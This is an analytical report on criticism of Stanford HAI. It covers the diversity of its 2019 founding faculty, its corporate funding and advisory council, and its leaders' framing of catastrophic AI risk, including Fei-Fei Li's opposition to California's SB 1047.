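# Criticism of Stanford HAI's leadership: diversity, industry ties and the framing of AI risk

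## What is Stanford HAI, and why was its founding faculty criticised?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute at Stanford University that studies artificial intelligence and its effects on people. It opened on 18 March 2019 with a mission to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition". It draws on faculty from all seven Stanford schools, funds research, trains policymakers and produces the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field. Critics have since objected to the make-up of its founding faculty, its ties to industry, its founding director's work outside the university and how it frames the dangers of AI.

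Stanford HAI was first led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had directed Stanford's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost. In their founding essay, Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), they trace the idea to a conversation in Li's driveway in 2016. Li complained that the people building AI all seemed to come from mathematics, computer science and engineering, with too few philosophers and historians involved and very few women or people from underrepresented groups. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* reported that HAI aimed to raise $1 billion from donors.

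In the essay, "human-centered" meant three things: researchers should study and forecast AI's impact on people and steer its development accordingly, AI applications should augment human abilities rather than replace them, and machine intelligence should become as subtle as human intelligence. The computer scientist James Landay, another of the founders, had insisted on the phrase, which he adapted from "human-centered computing", a term from his field, human-computer interaction. According to Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), people at the institute used the phrase in different senses for years before Landay proposed a stricter definition, under which designers should consider users, affected communities and society at large from the beginning of a project, and choosing a worthy subject such as health is not enough by itself.

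Landay became co-director in 2024 and, judging by the titles on Stanford HAI's *James Landay* profile page, sole director between January and April 2026. In May 2026 the university merged HAI with its data science initiative under the HAI name and left Landay in charge, as Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* announced. Li became co-chair of HAI's advisory council, an outside group that also helps it raise money, and special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. She kept the title of founding director. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and advisor.

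### The dispute of March 2019

At its launch, HAI declared that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity". Three days later, on 21 March, the cybersecurity executive Chad Loder quoted that sentence on Twitter and contrasted it with HAI's faculty page. The page listed 121 people, and Loder wrote that "not a single faculty member is Black". Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, reproduced the post.

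*Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), HAI's account of its launch, quotes Li as telling the audience that AI's creators "need to represent humanity". Her next sentence mentions gender, age, ethnicity and cultural background before academic disciplines. Although disciplines take up most of the founding essay, HAI could therefore hardly have answered the criticism by saying that it meant only a mix of disciplines.

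A Gizmodo reporter emailed Stanford on the morning of Loder's post. According to Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’*, HAI then quickly added Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy, to the page. An archived copy showed that she had not been listed before, and the reporter saw her entry, and later her biography, appear while writing the article. Gizmodo called this "a weird feat of public relations". The timing suggests that the email prompted the change, but the motive is unclear. Bidadanure had spoken at HAI's opening event that week, so her absence may have been an oversight. Gizmodo did not report how she identifies, so readers have to infer why her name mattered.

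Gizmodo also counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63 percent. Quartz reported that of the 121 faculty members first announced, more than 100 "appeared to be white" and a majority were male.

The figures differ partly because Gizmodo counted white men, while Quartz counted white people of both sexes. If both looked at much the same list, the gap between their results implies between 20 and 30 white women, which is plausible. The difference between 114 and 121 is harder to explain. HAI was editing the page that week, and Gizmodo remarked that its figure could apparently change at any moment, but adding Bidadanure would have raised the total, not lowered it. Neither outlet explained its method.

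The page also left out some of the participating faculty. Adams's launch announcement for the university, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put their number at 200. Loder's post described a list of about three-fifths of them, and nobody seems to have reported on the rest.

### What a count by appearance can show

A page of photographs can show a lopsided pattern, but it can't establish how the people in them identify. Official statistics record that, though only roughly. When the university released detailed figures in February 2021, its provost, Persis Drell, cautioned in Stanford University's *New demographic data released on Stanford students, faculty and staff* (2021) that some people had not seen themselves in the categories offered and others had declined to answer. Of the two claims about HAI, "none" is more vulnerable to error,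 because one misread face or missing name could make it false, while "more than 100 of 121" would still be true after several mistakes.

The absence of Black professors from HAI's list of 121 names is weak evidence that HAI chose any worse than Stanford as a whole. The nearest full figures come from two years later, when The Stanford Daily's *Stanford’s professoriate faculty slowly diversifies* (2021) counted 45 Black professors among 2,279, just under 2 percent, down from 49 a decade earlier. At that rate, a list of 121 would include two or three. If HAI had picked its names at random from the whole faculty, the chance of picking no Black professors would have been about 9 percent (2,234 divided by 2,279, raised to the power of 121), which is unlikely but not remarkable.

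HAI's list may well have been whiter than Stanford's faculty as a whole, but we can't tell from these numbers. White professors made up 66.8 percent of Stanford's faculty in 2020–21. At that rate, about 81 of the 121 people on HAI's list would have been white, at least 20 fewer than Quartz reported. But the official categories separate white from Hispanic professors, and an observer working from photographs may not. If Quartz's reporter counted everyone who was neither Black nor Asian as white, Stanford's proportions would give about 96, and the remaining difference of five or so could be chance.

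Data on AI as a field are thinner. *Race Against the Machine*, a textbook chapter, cites the 2021 AI Index as showing that African Americans made up 2.4 percent of people with AI doctorates in the United States. At that rate, a list of 121 would include about three African Americans, but new doctorates and senior professors are different populations, and there seems to be no racial breakdown of AI professors for 2019. Quartz cited the AI Index as showing that women made up less than 20 percent of AI professors. At Stanford, women held 30 percent of all professorships in 2019–20 and 19 percent of those in engineering, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford in the 2010s* (2020). No outlet published the number of women on HAI's list, but the two press counts imply that white women alone made up about a fifth of it.

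So the roster probably looked much like the pool that HAI recruited from. This is only a partial defence, because HAI had promised a group that resembled humanity, which is a much higher standard than resembling Stanford. Stanford also lagged behind other universities. At the end of the 2010s, 8 percent of its professors were from underrepresented minorities, which was below the national average. The University of California raised its share from 8 to 11 percent between 2010 and 2019.

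### The charge of erasure

Rumman Chowdhury, who then led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, told Quartz that AI ethics risked repeating the early history of programming. Women did that work when employers thought of it as typing, but their role was forgotten once programming brought money and power. Chowdhury said people had been making the case for AI ethics for years to little interest, and that a "movement for human-centric AI" had suddenly appeared now that the subject affected Silicon Valley's finances. Chowdhury feared "the erasure of all the women and women of color" who had built the industry.

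If Chowdhury is right, a few more hires would not repair the damage, because the complaint is about who gets credit and authority. But the complaint is an inference about a whole movement, and Chowdhury does not accuse HAI of any particular act in the remarks Quartz printed.

Quartz named ten women prominent in the study of AI's social harms or in groups working to diversify the field, among them Joy Buolamwini, who had shown that facial recognition works markedly worse on people of color, and Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the group Black in AI. None of the ten was among the 19 distinguished fellows named in Adams's announcement, most of whom were famous computer scientists and industry researchers. The fellows did include Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, who had co-written an early paper on bias in computer systems in the 1990s. One of Quartz's ten, Kate Crawford, spoke at the launch, and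 HAI's own write-up gave several paragraphs to her criticism of police algorithms and to the question of which communities would have a say. HAI was also already funding research on gender and ethnic bias in algorithms. It clearly knew of this work and gave it a platform, but the most prestigious titles went mostly to other people. It is unknown whether HAI had offered any to the ten.

Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, went further and doubted the institute's sincerity. In the Guardian article *‘Bias deep inside the code’* (Levin, 2019), she worried that HAI's other stated values might be "empty PR spin" and the institute a vanity project for those attached to it. The vanity project remark is the closest any of these critics came to accusing HAI's leaders personally, but Lum presented it as a worry and offered no evidence beyond the faculty roster.

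The argument resumed in August 2021, when HAI opened the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) to study large general-purpose AI models. Eight months earlier, Google had fired Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems trained on huge quantities of text that now power chatbots. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru and had also lost her job there, spoke at the center's first workshop. CRFM's published programme lists her talk as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". This report has only a second-hand account of what she said about HAI. She reportedly scrolled through the institute's list of people, remarked on how alike the founding faculty were, and called the exclusions unintentional. She argued that people who do not think about their implicit biases still signal that some people are more welcome than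 others. Mitchell also reportedly found the workshop more inclusive. Several other critics of language models had declined invitations to it, which complicates any claim that Stanford had simply shut them out.

In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the center's new term "foundation models" an attempt at erasure, because people who searched for it would not find the history of Gebru's dismissal. Percy Liang, the center's director, replied that the term stressed how unfinished the models were, and that foundations can be shaky.

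Two months later, Bommasani and Liang (2021) responded for the center in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, acknowledging a risk that the new term would lessen or even erase the history and criticism attached to "large language model". They kept the new term, arguing that the old one was too narrow for systems that also learn from images or proteins, and that calling a model a foundation made its flaws more serious because so much would rest on it. They described weeks of debate and a tournament among candidate names. They largely conceded Whittaker's point about the name's effect, but only the timing supports the claim that Stanford intended that effect. They also called diversity necessary but not sufficient for putting people at the centre of AI development.

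### HAI's replies, and what followed

HAI did not contest the criticism. On 22 March 2019 it told Gizmodo that "we're not where we should be", though it was proud of the faculty it had assembled. It said it was recruiting 20 new faculty members and funding research grants, with diversity a top priority in both. It also pointed to AI4ALL, a nonprofit that began at Stanford and introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI. A spokesperson told Quartz that the problem would "take years to fix", that HAI's leadership team was 30 percent female and that a woman had co-founded the institute.

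Most of HAI's answer to Loder was already in Adams's launch announcement, which set out a plan to hire at least 20 faculty, ten of them junior fellows, and named AI4ALL as a partner. The announcement described the posts by academic field and did not mention demographics. HAI was now in effect promising to fill existing vacancies with diversity in mind. AI4ALL works with students, so any effect on who becomes a professor would take many years. Loder had asked about race, but the 30 percent figure was about sex, and Quartz did not say whom it covered. The eight faculty leaders in the launch announcement included two women, Li and the economist Susan Athey, so HAI must have been counting a larger group.

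The first visible change came that December, when Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) announced the appointments of Michele Elam, a literature scholar who studies how cultures interpret race and gender, and Daniel Ho, a law professor whose subjects include antidiscrimination law. Both already taught at Stanford. Elam's brief included widening HAI's work in the arts and humanities, "particularly around issues of equity". HAI presented the appointments as a gain in expertise and did not link them to the row in March.

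In November 2023, Elam, Ho and the political scientist Rob Reich stepped down as associate directors and became senior fellows (Stanford HAI, 2023). A legal scholar, a computer musician and a specialist in intelligence and security replaced them. An archived copy of Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page from February 2025 lists 11 leaders. By November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page listed 15: Landay as director, Russell Wald as executive director, Li as founding director, and 12 faculty associate directors, who again included Ho and Reich. Elam remains a senior fellow and also holds a senior university post on AI and higher education. The leaders' disciplines range from astrophysics to music. Trying to work out the group's ethnic make-up from the names, photographs and titles on the page would repeat the weakness of the 2019 counts.

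It is unclear what became of the 20 hires. The 2026 merger announcement credits HAI with hiring junior and senior faculty but gives no number or names. At least one professor on the current list, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, holds a chair named after HAI.

HAI does not appear to have published demographic figures for its faculty, either in 2019 or since. Since May 2019, Stanford has had a public dashboard showing the sex and race of its professors by school or unit. More detailed tables from 2021 break the figures down by department, but only people with a Stanford login can see them because, as Drell explained, individuals in small groups could be identified. Even those tables may not help much, since most of HAI's faculty hold their posts in ordinary departments. HAI could replace the guesswork by surveying its own members and publishing the totals, with the smallest groups combined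 to protect privacy.

Landay still talks about diversity. In Stanford University's interview about the merger, *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era*, he said that human-centered AI "needs to be shaped with diverse communities, not imposed on them", and described partnerships with universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. But he did not discuss who is on HAI's own faculty.

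## Who pays for and advises HAI, and does that compromise its independence?

HAI has taken money and advice from the technology industry since it opened. It names many of the companies and donors involved but does not publish how much of its income comes from companies. Critics argue that such money steers research, though none of the critics discussed here has pointed to a case in which a funder changed an HAI finding.

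### Where the money comes from

HAI received $17.8 million in 2019–20, according to its annual report (Stanford HAI, 2021). Gifts made up 84 percent of that. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided another 11 percent, in the form of $2 million in credits for cloud computing. AWS was also a founding corporate member of HAI, along with IBM.

The table shows those figures alongside later ones from Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), its *Annual Report 2024* and its report for 2024–25.

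| Academic year | Total income | Gifts and other income | Endowment payouts | Sponsored research | Cloud credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | $17.8m | $14.9m (gifts only) | $0.8m | not listed | $2.0m |
| 2021–22 | $64.9m | $56.8m | $2.3m | $2.6m | $3.2m |
| 2023–24 | $39.1m | $31.9m | $4.5m | $2.7m | not listed |
| 2024–25 | $36.2m | $30.3m | $4.6m | $1.4m | not listed |

HAI does not report how much of its gift money came from companies, foundations or individuals, so only the cloud credits certainly came from companies. The corporate share was therefore at least 11 percent in 2019–20 and at least 5 percent in 2021–22, and it could have been much higher. The cloud credits HAI gives researchers have since fallen, from $2.5 million in Google credits and $330,000 in Microsoft credits in 2021–22 to $373,050 in total in 2024–25.

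Companies can also buy membership. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, a brochure for the top tier, advertises a "$5M annual membership" that lasts three years and includes a yearly fund of $1.155 million for research and other activities at Stanford. It is unclear whether a company pays the $5 million once or every year. It would direct about 69 percent of its money if it pays once, and about 23 percent if it pays every year. The funded work is to be "aligned with our members' AI and ML [machine learning] priorities". Members can also send staff to Stanford as visiting scholars, have their experts mentor doctoral students and raise their profile with potential recruits. Executives from Google, IBM and Wells Fargo endorse the program in the brochure.

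A wider group of companies belongs to HAI's affiliates program, which it described in 2024 as the largest at Stanford. That year's new members included American Express, LVMH, PwC and SAP. In 2024–25 HAI funded more than 50 new research projects through its industry programs and reported securing $22 million through them. We can't calculate what share of the year's income this was, because HAI did not say over how many years the companies would pay.

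The most prominent individual donor is LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gives jointly with Michelle Yee. The grants named after them made up more than half of the research grants in HAI's accounts for 2021–22, 2023–24 and 2024–25, including $6.1 million of the $10.4 million in 2023–24. Faculty review the proposals, which also go through an ethics review. Dalio Philanthropies has paid for HAI's smaller seed grants, as Steve and Roberta Denning did earlier, and Martin and Millie Lau have supported its fellowships. HAI's accounts do not give the size of each donor's gift.

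### Who sits on the advisory council

Hoffman, who has also been a director of Microsoft, chaired the advisory council from HAI's launch until at least 2024. Most of the members that Stanford HAI listed for 2019–20 were technology executives or investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Facebook's then chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer, and senior Microsoft executives Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott. A few members came from other fields, such as the union leader Mary Kay Henry, the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

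Some of the council's members were also HAI donors. Steve Denning was its vice chair, and HAI's director still holds the title "Denning Director". HAI faculty hold posts named after two other members, the early Google investor Ram Shriram and the Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang.

Since May 2026 Li has chaired the council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. In the interview Stanford published about HAI's merger, Hennessy said the council would offer an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" HAI needs. In earlier annual reports, HAI described the council's job only as giving expert advice.

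Hennessy became chair of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2018. In its interview, the university introduces him as a past president of Stanford and does not mention Alphabet. If he still chaired Alphabet when he took over the council, the chair of a company that funds HAI was helping to lead HAI's fundraising. That would be a conflict of interest, because a private stake could sway his judgment, whether or not it did. The council doesn't formally run HAI, but its members have regular access to the people who do.

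### The argument that funding shapes research

Critics argue that funders can influence research and the advice policymakers receive without anyone giving an order or falsifying a result. In their account, companies and rich donors choose which researchers and topics to support, and researchers who need money learn what funders like and shift their work towards it, perhaps without noticing. The critics say policymakers then hear from those researchers and take their views as the neutral judgment of a university.

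Matthew Frank, a student columnist, applied this argument to HAI in Stanford Politics in October 2020. Frank wrote that companies influenced which questions academics studied as well as what they concluded, and complained that HAI kept the amounts of corporate donations private. That complaint still largely holds. But his main example of a tainted result came from Oxford, where a Google-funded team had argued that EU law gave people no right to an explanation of decisions machines made about them. Other researchers disputed the paper, but their disagreement does not show that Google's grant produced its conclusion. Frank said it was "not difficult to imagine" the same thing at HAI, but gave no example. He did not question the motives of people who had moved from technology companies to Stanford.

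Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* (May 2024) gives some support to the last step, in which policymakers mistake funded experts for neutral ones. Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, had invited 22 academics to Capitol Hill to bring "some objectivity" to the debate on AI. The watchdog found that 15 of them had ties to large technology companies and that Khanna had not disclosed these ties. Four of the 15 were connected with HAI: Li, Rob Reich, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose Digital Economy Lab at HAI had received money from Google and from Schmidt's investment fund.

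But the Tech Transparency Project counted ties very broadly. The only tie it listed for Reich was his work at HAI. It also counted Kristian Lum, who had doubted HAI's sincerity in 2019, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. The institute began with money from Google and Microsoft but later refused such funding and became one of the industry's sharper critics. So a tie of this kind doesn't reliably predict what someone will say. The failure to disclose was Khanna's, and the project did not report that the four from HAI had hidden anything.

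### What the "Grey Hoodie" study measured

The broadest evidence comes from Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They used published CVs and websites to record whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. They then broadened the count to include anyone who had received doctoral or postdoctoral funding from one of these companies, or had ever worked for one, even as an intern or consultant.

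The table gives their results for professors whose ties they could establish.

| University | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 17 of 32 (53%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| MIT | 22 of 36 (61%) | 31 of 35 (89%) |
| Stanford | 20 of 36 (56%) | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Berkeley | 18 of 45 (40%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| All four | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |

The percentages are uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether 25 of Stanford's 61 professors had received direct funding. The true share at Stanford could be anywhere from 33 to 74 percent. Stanford does not stand out from the other three universities. The sample also covered its computer science department, not HAI's broader faculty. Among Stanford professors who had published on AI ethics, six of the eight whose funding was known had received company money, but eight people are too few to support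 much of a conclusion.

More importantly, the study counted ties but did not test whether they changed anyone's findings. Testing that would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question. Even a clear difference could mean either that companies changed researchers' minds or that they picked researchers who already agreed with them. Critics would object to either, but only the first would mean that money altered someone's judgment.

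Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge much of this. They write that they cannot prove companies intend to influence academics, and that we know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. They also say they are not questioning individual researchers' integrity. They claim that repeated contact with a funder can shift people's views without anyone planning it. They think disclosure is too weak a remedy and favour ending or severely limiting the financial relationships. At HAI, that would mean ending or greatly shrinking the membership programs.

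The closest parallel to HAI in their paper is Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. They observe that it has mostly kept quiet about ethical problems caused by its funders. They concede that the funding may not be the reason, but say it is unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing a third of its budget has no effect. HAI doesn't publish what share of its funding comes from companies, so we can't tell whether it is more or less exposed than Vector.

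### What HAI promises

Etchemendy defended HAI's independence in HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (10 October 2019), seven months after the institute opened. He wrote that it was seeking money from five kinds of source so as not to depend on any one: federal research funding, foundations, individual donors, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. He said that HAI kept "complete intellectual and operational independence" and that no outsider set its research agenda or decided what it found or published. He added that HAI would make its own decisions about hiring, events and policy recommendations.

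Etchemendy argued that technology companies would do the most to determine how AI affected people, so HAI had to make sure their perspective was "fairly represented" alongside that of their critics. This is a reasonable aim for an institute that wants to influence how companies behave. But companies can pay for visiting scholars, research projects and regular meetings with faculty, and most of their critics can't. If HAI wants both sides fairly represented, it has to make up that difference itself. It already does some of this. In 2024–25, for example, it brought 32 people from nonprofits and education to campus for a two-day workshop.

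The statement refers readers to a fundraising policy, which Reich quoted from when the Tech Transparency Project asked about his ties. The policy says HAI refuses gifts, or conditions on gifts, that "might compromise the independence, accuracy, or autonomy of our work" or restrain what its researchers say. Under this policy, a company could not pay HAI to suppress a paper or demand a favourable result. If HAI enforces it, the policy addresses the most basic concern, that donors could directly control HAI's work. No source reports a breach.

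It does much less about the choice of topics. Stanford HAI's donor appeal, *Support HAI*, invites individuals, companies and foundations to pay $100,000 for a seed project or $1 million for a whole track of research on an issue such as health or education. This is not unusual. Stanford University's template letter for company gifts, *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), has a blank for the program or activity the money will support. The membership brochure goes further by offering companies research that fits their own priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no outsider sets the agenda. HAI could reply that its faculty still decide which projects to take on, and that steering one project doesn't give a company control over the institute's direction.

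The results are visible but mostly harmless. The industry collaborations that Stanford HAI highlighted in 2024 included a project on investment strategies and one that added financial tasks to CRFM's standard tests of language models. Even if nobody biased either project, the funding may have affected how the researchers spent their time.

Self-censorship is even harder to rule out. A researcher who drops an idea because a funder might dislike it leaves no record, and a rule against restraining researchers' views cannot stop them from censoring themselves.

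### Work that criticised HAI's funders

HAI's best evidence of independence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which CRFM launched in October 2023. It scores developers of large AI models on how much they disclose about those models. The ten companies in the first edition averaged 37 out of 100, and HAI's leaders later wrote that the index had "exposed an alarming lack of transparency". The average rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to about 41 the following year, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

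The 2025 results show no obvious link to HAI's funding. IBM, a founding member, was in the most open group. But Google, which has given HAI cloud credits and taken part in the same membership program, scored in the middle, as did Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers suggested that these five had an incentive to avoid a low score but not to stand out. An institute that was protecting its funders would be unlikely to publish a yearly table of their shortcomings.

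Still, this criticism is fairly safe, because a company can raise its score by publishing more documents, and the index does not cover whether the company is too powerful or should have released a product at all.

In a 2021–22 project, CRFM's director, Percy Liang, used Microsoft cloud credits to study whether large AI models make decisions more alike across different tasks, an effect that Stanford HAI described as a new class of potential harms. Microsoft was supporting research into the dangers of a technology it was selling. CRFM researchers also reported in 2024 that none of the leading developers fully protected outsiders who test models for flaws.

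These cases show that HAI's researchers can criticise companies that fund it, but not how often someone decided against doing so. Agreement between HAI and its funders is also hard to interpret. HAI championed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give academics and start-ups access to expensive computing. Cloud companies might well profit from supplying it, but university researchers short of computing power had good reason to want the bill anyway.

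### Who pays to train congressional staff

HAI also teaches the people who write AI law, through a boot camp for congressional staff that it has run since at least 2022. In 2025, the boot camp was attended by 25 staffers and 43 faculty and scholars. HAI did not name a funder for it in that year's annual report, but its donations page lists educating policymakers among the things that supporters, including companies, can help pay for. Corporate money may therefore reach the boot camp, but no available source shows this. Congress requires staff to disclose privately sponsored travel, so their filings could show at least who paid for the trips. HAI could also tell the staff who attend where the rest of the boot camp's funding comes from.

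## Does HAI's human-centered framing play down catastrophic risk?

HAI's founding idea of "human-centered" AI allows for concern about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties, enormous damage or, at the extreme, human extinction. It asks researchers to forecast how AI will affect people, which would include the harm from a model that helped someone build a biological weapon. The criticism is that HAI's leaders treat present harms such as bias as real and catastrophic ones as speculative, and apply that ranking to policy. Nobody seems to have argued this at length against the institute itself, and most of the evidence comes from Li's public remarks and her opposition to one California bill.

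### From "science fiction" to "distraction"

The wording goes back to Stanford HAI's October 2019 statement on independence, in which Etchemendy wrote that policymakers and journalists needed to understand AI well enough to tell "genuine risks from the fears of science fiction". He didn't say which fears he meant, and he warned against hype in the same sentence. He also listed safety among the subjects HAI studied.

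Stanford HAI's interview notice *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* quotes Li in its headline as "more concerned about the risks that are here and now" and adds that existential worries are not her priority. In an interview about her memoir, Li said she respected the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that "intellectually, we should talk about all this". Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* describes her as less convinced than Hinton.

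In early 2025, TechCrunch reported that Li had set out three principles for AI policy, including that it should be based on science, not science fiction. This line was already familiar from the 2024 fight over the California bill, when the public broadcaster KQED reported that prominent people in the industry were dismissing safety concerns as science fiction, though many of them had raised such concerns themselves.

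Li went further in August 2026, in an interview for Bloomberg's program *The Circuit*. According to *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, a Chinese-language write-up by 小小 (2026), she criticised Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of machines ruling people as a distraction from real policy work, though she named no company or executive. She also thought it dangerous for anyone to believe they knew better than everyone else what was best for humanity. The write-up paraphrases Li, so her exact words may have been milder. PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* quotes Li from Bloomberg's coverage that week, but only on the public's distrust of AI, which she blamed partly on scientists' poor communication.

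Li seems to have moved from calling extinction a low priority to calling talk of it a distraction, and the second view has more consequences for policy. None of this amounts to denying that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The clearest test of that ranking is SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the California legislature passed in August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million.

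The bill targeted "critical harms". These covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them, and any other harm of comparable severity.

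Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

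The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

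### Li's objections and Marcus's reply

On 6 August 2024, three weeks before the final votes, Li (2024) published an op-ed in Fortune, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, urging lawmakers to reject the bill. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and AI entrepreneur, replied in an open letter. He accepted that she had written in good faith but thought she had misdescribed the bill. Legislators amended the bill that month, so the final text differs from the version Li criticised.

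Li's first objection was that when someone misused a model, the bill would also hold its original developer liable, although developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use. Marcus replied that they didn't have to, because the bill dealt with a few very severe harms and required reasonable safeguards, much of which companies had already promised governments they would provide. The final text supports him. It required "reasonable care" and excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. Budding coders would also have fallen well below its threshold of $100 million in training costs. But Li was right that a developer's duties would have extended to copies and some modified versions of its model, including ones in other people's hands, so a company that gave a model away would have had to consider what strangers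 might do with it.

Li's objection to the "kill switch" was weaker. She warned that programmers would stop building on open models if they feared the models could be deleted, and that this would "devastate the open-source community". Marcus understood the latest version of the bill to exempt models that had left the original developer's control. The final text does limit the shutdown duty to training and to copies "controlled by a developer", so anyone who had downloaded a model would have kept it. The exemption seems to have been in the bill before Li's op-ed appeared.

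She could have made a better argument about open models. The bill threatened open-source work through its ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and the liability behind that ban, much more than through the kill switch. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back or stop other people from removing its safeguards. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing the weights of its largest models.

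Li's third objection, that the bill would cripple academic research, depends largely on the same point. She conceded that universities' own models fell below the threshold, though she thought more public investment could push them over it. She also described the threshold as a set amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, whereas the final text required both. Marcus replied that companies able to spend that much were hardly "little tech", Li's term for the smaller firms she wanted to protect. Universities might still have suffered if companies had stopped releasing models for their students to study. Neither Li nor Marcus mentioned that the bill would have started planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for academic researchers, subject to funding. Li's omission is surprising because she called for more public investment in AI in the same op-ed.

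Her last objection is the most relevant to the charge against HAI. "Most alarmingly", she wrote, the bill did not address "the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". She was right about this, and Marcus did not answer the point. But California could deal with such harms in other laws. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed 17 other AI bills, including measures against election deepfakes.

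Li never mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties in her op-ed, so someone who knew the bill only from that piece would not have learned what it was meant to prevent. She did write that the bill failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", which suggests she took those issues seriously, and she offered to work with Wiener on a better law. But as Marcus complained, she made no concrete proposal to address the gravest risks. This is the best evidence for the charge, at least as it applies to Li.

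### Politicians, the veto and HAI's part in it

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, soon cited Li in a statement against the bill. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes Pelosi as calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". KQED reported that the bill's opponents had also enlisted Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two other members of Congress from the Silicon Valley area. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, called Li's open-source claim false and accused Democrats in Congress of amplifying such distortions. But the error it attributed to Lofgren and Khanna concerned whether official safety guidance existed, so it doesn't show that they repeated Li's claim.

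Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Brice reported that Newsom thought it too broad, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and that he preferred rules for AI used in high-risk settings. Li had similarly objected to regulating models by their size. But OpenAI had also urged a veto, and technology investors had lobbied hard for one. Elon Musk, more than a hundred Hollywood figures and, in one national poll, nearly 80 percent of voters supported the bill. There is no way to isolate Li's effect on the decision, but Newsom evidently valued her judgment, since he chose her to lead a group of researchers to advise on future legislation.

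HAI's role is harder to establish. Li was its co-director when she wrote the op-ed, which called for a "human-centered" society, but she wrote under her own name. Fortune's note about her mentioned neither HAI nor the company she had co-founded. The main evidence that the institute took part comes from Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill and has ties to HAI himself. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter celebrating the veto, Ng (2024) thanked "Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's HAI, who connected with politicians".

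Ng counted them among the people "instrumental" in defeating SB 1047, along with investors and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But he did not say whom HAI had met or what it had told them. HAI talks to politicians as part of its normal work, and thanks from an ally are not enough to show that it campaigned against the bill.

### The report Li co-led

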